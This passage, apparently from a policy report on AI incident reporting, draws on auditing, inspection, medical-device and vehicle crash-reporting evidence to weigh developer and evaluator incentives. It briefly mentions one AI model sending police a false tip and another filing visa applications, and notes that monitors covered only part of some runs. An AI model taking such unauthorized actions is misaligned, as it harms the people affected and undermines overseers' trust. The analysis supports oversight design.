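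Lawyers can reinforce the incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, describes firms suppressing investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to expect AI to be different.

A company may monitor only part of its systems' activity because monitoring is expensive or because it prefers not to know about problems. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it reported. Cost alone could explain that. An evaluator who sees only how many incidents a company reports cannot tell which reason applies.

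### Paying evaluators for each violation

Evaluators' incentives matter too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government decides how to pay those regulators. In the model, paying regulators for each violation they catch fails.

A regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, investing has a net cost of 1 and lets the regulator catch unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. Companies see whether the regulator invested and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Over a range of moderate risks, they do so only if it has invested.

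The government can pay the regulator a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Alternatively, the government can pay 1.2 in every case and take the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme "Vigilant Incentives".

| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Regulator's profit with a bounty | Regulator's profit with vigilant incentives |
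|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in good testing | Develop safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Do not invest | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

A bounty pays a regulator for the violations it catches. If the regulator invests, it deters companies from behaving unsafely and has no violations to catch. It therefore does better by not investing, and the companies behave unsafely. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that invests would still have no violations to catch. Vigilant incentives pay the regulator for preventing unsafe behaviour, so investing is worthwhile as long as the payment covers the cost.

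The remedy has drawbacks in Bova and colleagues' simulations, where regulators and companies learn by copying successful rivals. Some regulators become complacent once companies are behaving well, and unsafe behaviour returns. The scheme also slows some development that is worth the risk. And the government has to discover the violations that a regulator missed in order to know when to take the money back.

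An evaluation office that had to justify its budget by the number of faults it found would face a similar problem, at least if developers could see how hard it was looking. Incident reports could help expose poor evaluators, because a serious incident in a system that had just passed evaluation would suggest that the evaluator had missed something. Reports from users would be better for this than reports from developers, who benefit from a lenient evaluator.

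### Journalists as a substitute for regulators

Where regulation is weak, journalists can make discovery both more likely and more damaging to the developer. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who monitor AI companies and tell users which ones take safety seriously. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier model of users, developers and regulators by adding commentators, including journalists, with their own interests.

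If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe product finds no customers. A developer then makes its product safe whenever sales are worth more than the added cost of safety, even if the regulator does nothing. But commentators investigate only if it pays. In the model's payoffs, when users follow the advice, this requires

cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

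Suppose a commentator gains 10 in reputation from correct advice, loses 20 from wrong advice, and is wrong 20% of the time when guessing. Wrong advice therefore leaves the commentator 30 worse off than correct advice, so an investigation is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2 × 30 = 6. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that good governance depends on managing the incentives and costs of high-quality commentary.

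When commentators investigate regulators instead, users avoid every product under a lax regulator, so a developer that spends money on safety still loses its customers. Under an effective regulator, users adopt even unsafe products, and the developer's only reason to be safe is the regulator's penalty.

In the model, all incidents are equally hard to investigate. In reality, a journalist can check a chatbot's shocking answer in an afternoon but may need months and confidential data to show that a credit-scoring system is unfair. Press coverage therefore gives developers the most reason to report spectacular incidents, which outsiders would probably have noticed anyway.

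### When candour pays

Reporting can also earn a developer money. If reporting gained the developer in the first example more than $3.2 million, perhaps by keeping the contract of a hospital group that values openness, it would cost less than silence. Business customers have reason to care because they bear some of the cost when a model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider selling AI access to businesses and finds that it can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Audits and fines increase that investment further but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI.

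That model covers making systems safer but not disclosing incidents. Customers can pay more for a safer system only if they can recognise one, and incident reports can mislead them because a developer that searches harder has more to report. Disclosing incidents openly is therefore most profitable when customers ask how a company finds its incidents as well as how many it has found.

A rival's disclosure can also make reporting less expensive than silence. Suppose a competitor announces the same fault in its own chatbot. Evaluators and journalists start looking for the fault elsewhere, which raises the chance of discovery from 30% to 45%. A second announcement also attracts less attention, which reduces the cost of publicity from $3 million to $2 million. Reporting now costs $7 million and silence $7.2 million, so the developer reports.

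A developer has more reason to report its incidents when it has hidden several and the discovery of one would expose the rest. Suppose it has hidden five, each with an independent 30% chance of being discovered, and that discovering any one leads investigators to the others. The chance that investigators discover at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the expected cost of hiding all five is 0.832 × $80 million, or about $67 million. Reporting all five would cost $40 million. Thorough investigation of discovered incidents therefore encourages reporting, although equally thorough investigation of self-reported incidents discourages it.

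The developer's cheapest option would be to report four of the five incidents and hide the other, at an expected cost of $36.8 million. This would no longer be the cheapest option if evaluators examining the four were likely to find the fifth. A company's public admission of some incidents is therefore weak evidence that it has admitted all of them.

Developers sometimes report incidents when the law may not require it, as OpenAI did when it told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip and disclosed the visa applications that another model had filed. These cases suggest that companies don't always hide what they can, but Hugging Face, the police and the State Department already held evidence of what had happened, so the companies could not rely on secrecy. They may have disclosed the incidents out of honesty or because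 discovery was likely. An incident that only the developer could have found would be a better test, but outsiders would learn of it only if the developer reported it.

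## Field experiments and inspection records from other industries

One way to learn what companies leave out of their reports is to inspect a random sample of companies and compare the results with what similar companies say about themselves. Norway's environmental agency did this with importers of toys, electronics and building products. Elsewhere, economists have worked with regulators to test who should pay auditors, and whether inspectors do better when they choose whom to inspect using their own judgement, past records, complaints or random selection. None of these studies involved AI.

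### Self-audits and visits in Norway

In 2007 the agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in goods from Asia. It knew little about the roughly 2,000 importers, so it sorted them by type and size and drew lots within each group. A civil servant visited some firms and filled in a form about their products, waste handling and knowledge of the rules. Other firms filled in the same form themselves. Because chance decided which firms got a visit, both groups should have broken the rules about equally often.

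Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed all 534 audits from the first three rounds. Officials found at least one violation in 54% of the 114 visits, but in only 30% of the 420 self-audits. If the visits caught every violator, the self-audits missed about 44% of them. (The paper says 80%, which is the gap as a share of the lower figure.)

The gap doesn't prove that firms lied. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and a visitor may notice things that a form doesn't capture. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the firms may have left out only minor ones. But an official deciding where to look next has the same problem whether a firm lied or misunderstood the rules.

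Both audit visits and self-audits improved firms' later behaviour. Among firms that the agency had not audited the year before, 41% had a violation, compared with 26% of firms it had audited. Visits reduced the violation rate by 28 percentage points, and self-audits reduced it by 12.

The agency also sent some importers a letter announcing more frequent audits, but this had no detectable effect. Officials later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Some firms may not have read the letter. Telle also suggests that firms may wait to comply until an inspector finds a violation, because the agency normally answers a first violation with a warning, although the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison.

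### American plants that reported themselves

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, reached a more favorable view of self-reporting. They found that US regulators treated voluntary reports of violations as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and shifted enforcement away from companies that reported. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then complied better and improved their environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the regulators had been right to shift enforcement away from them.

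The conclusions in a 2008 version of the paper were more cautious. On average, plants that made the commitment had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects at plants with clean records and not at those with a history of problems.

These companies chose whether to come forward, and well-run companies may be both more willing to do so and more likely to improve anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that a voluntary report can identify a conscientious company than that reporting improves a company's conduct.

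The Norwegian importers, by contrast, had to fill in the agency's form, so the sample included firms that would never have volunteered anything. The two studies also differ because Telle asked whether self-audits revealed the violations that visits did, while Toffel and Short asked how companies behaved after a disclosure. A plant that reported and repaired one leak could run more cleanly for years even if it had not reported a second leak.

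Regulators who reduce scrutiny after a disclosure also give companies an incentive to report a minor harm and hide a worse one, a problem Kaplow and Shavell analysed. Checking a company's record before reducing scrutiny, as the 2008 results suggest, would remove some of that incentive.

Short argues in *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that regulators can make companies' promises to police themselves more meaningful, and that watching companies does this better than warning them. The evidence came from hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. This finding fits the Norwegian results, where visits changed behaviour but the letter did not.

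### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, the company under audit hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to pay a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of their sample. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

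The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
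- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors often reported figures slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The table gives the share of dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

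| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

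Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, since better information changed behaviour only at plants that were likely to be penalised. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

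The size of the fall is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

In a typical year, about 30% of the plants sent in no audit report, so a regulator who read only the reports would have missed them. Pollution fell less among the plants that did report, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that the dirtiest plants under the old system tended not to file.

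The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all four. There is some separate evidence that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy had an effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated their readings, and repeat readings would do little if plants could still pick an auditor known to be lenient.

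The bonus rewarded accuracy instead of paying for each violation, so it avoided a problem in Bova and colleagues' model, where an evaluator who deters violations earns nothing. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the people repeating the readings might collude with auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

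### Random inspections and chosen ones

The same researchers tested the Gujarat regulator's own inspections at the same time. That study covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments. The regulator doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that these plants complied only slightly better than the rest.

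In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants given extra visits were cited for violations more than twice as often as the others. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. Its ordinary visits already focused on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten.

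Duflo and colleagues built a model of the regulator and the plants to compare the two ways of choosing. In its simulations, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This figure is a model estimate, although the weak effect of the real random visits is consistent with it. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

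The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that identified dangerous workplaces and randomly assigned some of its inspections among them. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. This implies that workplaces would have averaged about 27 such injuries over that period without an inspection.

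They then used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This is useful to regulators because expected injuries are much easier to estimate than the effect of a visit.

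Both rules depend on injury figures. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania writes that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many compliant firms and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. Machine learning can make better use of recorded injuries, but it reveals little about injuries that employers leave out.

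Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) compared two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect in Boston with the judgement of inspectors. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a more complex model that also used customer reviews from Yelp. Both did far better than the inspectors, and the complex model was only slightly better than the simple one.

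Only the Gujarat study compared judgement with random selection, which may explain why these results seem to conflict over how far to trust an inspector's judgement. Judgement did better there, probably for two reasons. A few plants did much of the polluting, and the regulator had a fair idea which they were. It also saved its harshest penalties for them, so a random visit to an ordinary violator led to little more than a citation. In Boston, the inspectors' judgement was compared with a list of past violations, which is much harder to beat than random selection. In Norway, where the agency had almost no information and violations were common, inspectors found violations on more than half of their random visits.

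Random inspections are still useful because they can find faults that nobody reports. Suppose that five of 100 AI systems have a dangerous fault, an office can examine ten systems a year, and an examination always finds the fault. Random selection would find one faulty system every two years on average. An expert guided by reports might find three in the first year. But if nobody ever complains about the other two, the expert may never examine them, while ten random examinations have a 19% chance each year of including at least one.

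Random visits also let a regulator measure how well its own methods work. Johnson and colleagues could estimate what an inspection prevents because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random, and the Gujarat regulator learned how good its choices were only because it had to make some visits at random. The evidence favours informed choice for catching the worst offenders this year, but a regulator that never inspects at random has little way of knowing whether it chooses well.

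### Complaints as a guide to restaurant inspections

Boston, Chicago, Las Vegas and New York have experimented with using reviews or tweets to help choose which restaurants to inspect. Part of the case for this came from a Seattle study, which reported that the words in Yelp reviews could identify unhygienic restaurants with 83% accuracy, better than past inspections could.

Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, obtained the original code and found that this result depended on which inspections the study had used. The study had kept only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, half with very bad scores and half with perfect ones. It had also taken the perfect scores in order from a sorted list, so the same restaurants appeared repeatedly and the software could learn to recognise their names.

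When Altenburger and Ho picked the perfect scores at random instead, the accuracy of predictions from review words fell to 69%, compared with 71% for inspection history. On the full data, the figures were 62% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%. When they then tried to predict each restaurant's exact score, adding Yelp data to past inspections, location and type of cuisine did not improve the predictions. Used alone, reviews reduced the error by only about 5%.

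Boston's complex algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it did only slightly better than the simple one, and that gain may have come from its complexity rather than from the reviews.

Customers can judge only what they see, smell and taste. *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (INFORMS, 2026), a release about a newer study of New York restaurants, reports that reviews contain meaningful information about pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature, but little about many less visible problems.

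Complaints can also send inspectors to the wrong restaurants. In Food Safety News (2019), Ho and Altenburger describe matching more than 77,000 New York inspections with food poisoning complaints to the city's 311 line. Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score, and Yelp reviews in Seattle showed the same pattern. Food poisoning usually takes days to develop, but people tend to blame their last meal, so prejudice can easily influence which restaurant they report. A city that followed the complaints would inspect Asian restaurants more often than other restaurants that were just as clean.

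The comparison depends on inspection scores being a fair measure of hygiene, which they may not be, because some inspectors are stricter than others. Altenburger and Ho warn that a system trained to predict scores could send still more inspectors to the areas where the strict ones already work.

### What carries over to AI

The auditor experiment probably applies best to AI, because it was mainly about auditors' incentives. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator can also drop one who is too critical. From 2028, the Illinois law will require large developers to hire their own auditors, much as the Gujarat factories did. An AI auditor with a reputation to protect might behave better than a small firm selling cheap audits. But Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditing and credit rating in the United States had a few large, well-known firms and still produced unreliable reports.

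Repeating the evaluator's measurements would be harder. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, but two competent AI evaluators may write different tests and reach different conclusions without either being dishonest. The developer may also have changed the model between the two visits. If the developer keeps a copy of the old version, a second evaluator can rerun the first one's tests to check whether the results were reported honestly. This would not show whether the first evaluator had chosen easy tests, which is probably the simplest way to please a client.

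Experiments like Norway's are almost impossible to repeat with the leading AI companies because there are so few of them. Suppose an office visits five developers and sends a form to five others. Even if the true rates were 54% and 30%, as in Norway, chance would typically move the measured gap by about 30 percentage points, which is more than the true gap of 24. But an office with ten developers to watch could visit them all, so the evidence on targeting is more relevant to choosing among their many products, or among the thousands of clinics, banks and employers that use those products.

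The threefold advantage in Gujarat is probably too optimistic an estimate for those choices. The regulator there had poor information, but it could still identify many of the worst plants and use pollution readings to correct its mistakes. An office reviewing AI incidents has no common unit for comparing a bad medical answer with a biased loan decision. The systems with the most complaints may only have the most visible faults, as restaurants with mice do.

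Past inspections are also likely to be a weaker guide for AI systems. A restaurant usually has the same kitchen and mostly the same management from year to year, but a developer can replace a model within months. A record of how a company behaves, such as how quickly it detects incidents and whether it keeps its logs, should stay useful for longer, but none of these studies tested that. The same doubt applies to OSHA's result, since an inspection can prevent injuries for five years only if the workplace doesn't change too much in that time.

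Complaints may be more useful for AI than for restaurants, at least for now. Seattle's reviews added nothing to the predictions because the health department already had years of inspection scores. A new AI office has no such record, so its situation is closer to the case in which reviews did improve the predictions slightly.

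## Reports that manufacturers must file: medicines, medical devices and automated vehicles

The importers and factories in those experiments knew that an official might visit. US regulators of medicines, medical devices and cars rely more on what manufacturers tell them. Manufacturers' reports go back decades for medicines and devices, and to 2021 for automated driving. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can already order recalls of unsafe products that contain AI. The state offices that receive AI companies' incident reports have no comparable power.

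### Unreported side effects and the effect of publicity

Most side effects of medicines go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies, and in the median study 94% of side effects never reached a reporting system. At that rate, each report represents about 17 cases. But the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so one report could represent between about 6 and 50 cases. An evaluator who multiplied every count by 17 could greatly overestimate or underestimate the number of cases.

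American drug companies must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it, but they rely on other people to report side effects to them. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* counted 32.8 million reports on the FDA's system in March 2026. About 49% originated with health professionals and 48% with consumers.

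Publicity can multiply reports of harm even when a product has become no more harmful. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, in New Zealand. According to *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009), by Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie, the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in 18 months after newspapers and television took up the story. The rate of reporting rose roughly two-thousandfold. Tests found that the new tablets contained the same drug in the right dose. Many of the patients did feel ill, and their reports justified testing the tablets, but not increasing scrutiny in proportion to the number of reports.

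Analysts can correct for a general rise in reporting, but not for attention to one product. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* found that serious reports about these agents, which doctors inject to make scans clearer, rose from 50 in 2014 to 350 in 2023. Serious reports about all medicines grew by 67% in the same period. At that rate, the 50 reports would have grown to about 84, so the general rise accounts for about 34 of the 300 extra reports, or 11%. The rest could reflect wider use, more harm or more attention to these agents, and the calculation can't show how much each contributed.

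### The duty to report faulty medical devices

A device manufacturer must report to the FDA when its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers must also report, but manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

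The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it launched a system that was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. The agency had been receiving about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates and keeping them in seven databases. These cost $37 million a year to run, or about $6 a report, apparently not counting the staff who read them.

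Manufacturers often hear nothing from the people who see a device fail. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals in which about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of studies, and results varied widely between studies. Because a single report in a career was enough to count, the share of events reported was probably even lower.

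A report also doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* looked at 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that the manufacturer itself had evaluated the device in 37% of cases. Some of the others may have been impossible to examine, for instance because the hospital had thrown them away.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

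Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was a laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, and the other was a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, with 275. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. Its own table rules this out, because the four most-reported product types together account for 82%.)

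Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are bad. Nobody knows how often people used them, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the reports on the glucose monitor attributed the problem to user error, in one case the use of expired test strips. HeartFlow, a heart-scan company, reported a false negative as an injury although it investigated and blamed an analyst rather than the software.

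A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, both about emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill a patient. An evaluator who ranked products by number of reports would put this platform near the bottom.

The reports often lack details an evaluator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, which matters because an AI device can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. The two reports classified as deaths both concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the text of neither indicated that the monitor had been involved.

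Some faults cannot be seen in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. Any one healthy patient could be explained by chance, since the prediction leaves a 20% chance of no disease. The error would show only if someone compared all 100 predictions with the results. No doctor would have a malfunction to report, so a trigger based on individual reports would never lead to an evaluation.

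Recalls reveal some of what the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. For 22 of those 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators.

Reports were still informative, because companies had recalled 27% of the 52 devices with a report in MAUDE and 3.4% of the rest. The comparison may overstate how informative the reports were, because some could have followed a recall, and the researchers matched records by name, which could have missed others. An office that examined only the devices with reports would have looked at 52 devices instead of 903, but it would have missed more than half of the recalled devices.

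### Late reports

A study in *The BMJ* by Alexander Everhart and colleagues measured how long manufacturers took to send 4.4 million device reports between September 2019 and December 2022. The figures come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

| Time from the manufacturer learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Share of reports |
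|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late. The release's headline figure of 1.2 million also includes reports with unusable dates. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Manufacturers reported 7% of deaths late, compared with 14% of malfunctions, which suggests that they give some priority to the most serious cases. But 22% of reports with usable dates were late for devices in the highest risk class, compared with 7% in the lowest.

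Late reports distort comparisons between manufacturers more when only some manufacturers are late. If three file six months late, their products look safe for six months while their competitors' reports arrive on time, whereas if every manufacturer were six months late, the FDA's information would be old but the comparisons would still be fair. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 after foam inside them broke down. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

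Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late, and they relied on the manufacturers for the date each had learned of an event. A company that misstated that date would appear to have reported on time. The data also exclude events that companies never reported.

### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required crash reports on both driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

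The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person, or if an airbag inflated. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious crashes involving automated driving go into a monthly report, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The maximum under California's AI law is $1 million per violation.

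The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines this broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including lawsuits and news stories, whether or not the company has verified it. The company therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating first. But it does not have to seek out missing details, and it does not have to tell NHTSA how many cars it has on the road or how far they drive.

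The 2025 amendment cut paperwork, and two of the cuts also removed ways to check on companies. Previously, every company had to file monthly even if it had nothing to report, and falsely stating that there were no crashes would have been a violation in itself. A company that files nothing now makes no such statement. A car manufacturer and the supplier of its driving system might also both have had to report the same crash, so if only one did, NHTSA would have learned that the other had not. Now one report is usually enough.

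The deadlines also changed from earlier versions, which gave companies one day to report some crashes. Companies now have five days to report severe crashes and a month to report others, which NHTSA argues keeps the safety benefits at a lower cost. Gailmard and colleagues similarly recommend dividing AI incidents by severity, with mandatory reporting for the most severe and voluntary reporting for the rest.

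### How a manufacturer learns of a crash

Only some cars automatically send data to their manufacturer after a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that automated vehicles usually have good recording equipment and data links, while cars with driver assistance vary widely in both. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, so a manufacturer without a good data link may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

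NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more. It also warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes.

By August 2025, Tesla had filed 2,308 of more than 2,600 reports on driver assistance, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. NHTSA attributed this partly to Tesla's having the largest fleet of such cars. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company. Without mileage figures and an estimate of how many crashes each competitor fails to hear about, nobody can tell from these counts whether Tesla's system is more or less dangerous than others.

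### Tesla's late reports

A data link can also fail. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many in a single batch and the others one by one. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

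NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla in September, listed more than 120 potentially late reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, how it maintained the computer systems behind its reports and whether faulty parts had stopped cars from sending data. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA asked about the sources from which Tesla said it had learned of the crashes, including an "Internal Data Process Review", a data privacy request, an employee's word of mouth and the National Transportation Safety Board, another federal agency.

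The cause of the delay matters legally. If a car never sent its data, Tesla may have had no notice of the crash and so missed no deadline. If the data reached Tesla's computers but nobody processed them, Tesla arguably did have notice, because information "in any form" counts under the order. The letters include questions about faulty communication modules and about older data that Tesla's systems had failed to flag as reportable, which suggests that both happened. A technical fault could explain both problems without any intent to hide crashes, but NHTSA would have been missing the same reports in either case.

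NHTSA could spot the late reports because each one gave the date of the crash. Crashes that Tesla had never reported were harder to find, and the agency relied on outside sources for those. The September letter mentioned allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes that customers had told the company about. In October, NHTSA cited a newspaper article when it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (2026).

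### From reports to defect investigations

The crash order has a much clearer path from a report to an evaluation than the AI laws do. NHTSA reads the reports, opens a preliminary investigation if it suspects a defect, and can then move to a more detailed engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. Its recent investigations of Tesla's driving systems began from several kinds of report.

| Subject | What prompted it | Position |
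|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and other poor visibility, opened October 2024 | Four of Tesla's own crash reports | Engineering analysis since March 2026, covering 3.2 million cars |
| Remote parking feature, opened January 2025 | An owner's complaint and media reports | Closed in April 2026 after software fixes |
| Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws, opened October 2025 | Owners' complaints, media reports and Tesla's crash reports | Still open in late April 2026 |
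| Robotaxis speeding in school zones, opened October 2026 | A petition with three videos | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |

The first case shows the order working as intended. Four reports, one of them about a pedestrian's death, led investigators to examine a system in millions of cars. A fixed threshold of, say, twenty reports would have delayed the investigation. The reports were useful because they described the conditions of each crash, so investigators could see what the four had in common.

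In the second case, Tesla had filed no crash reports about the feature, which lets owners move a parked car by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the investigation covered about 2.59 million cars and found mostly slow collisions with parked cars, garage doors and gates, without injuries. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had improved the software during the investigation, but added that this did not rule out a defect.

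An investigation prompted by outsiders may still depend on the manufacturer's data. In the case about traffic laws, NHTSA asked Tesla for a list of incidents and the related video and vehicle data. Tesla (2026) said it expected to finish the list on February 20 and could then start retrieving the files. NHTSA gave it until March 9. Investigators therefore waited five months after opening the case for the data that would show what the cars had done.

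The school-zone case concerns speeding without a crash, which Tesla has no duty to report. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists one complaint to the agency, three videos from social media and no reports from the manufacturer. The case involves about 1,000 vehicles. Tesla presumably has records of their speed, but it was the public who reported the incidents.

NHTSA can open an examination without waiting for an incident. On September 3, 2026, it began an audit of how Tesla had certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met safety standards. Tesla began commercial service with the vehicle the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) attributes the audit to public information and cites no crash.

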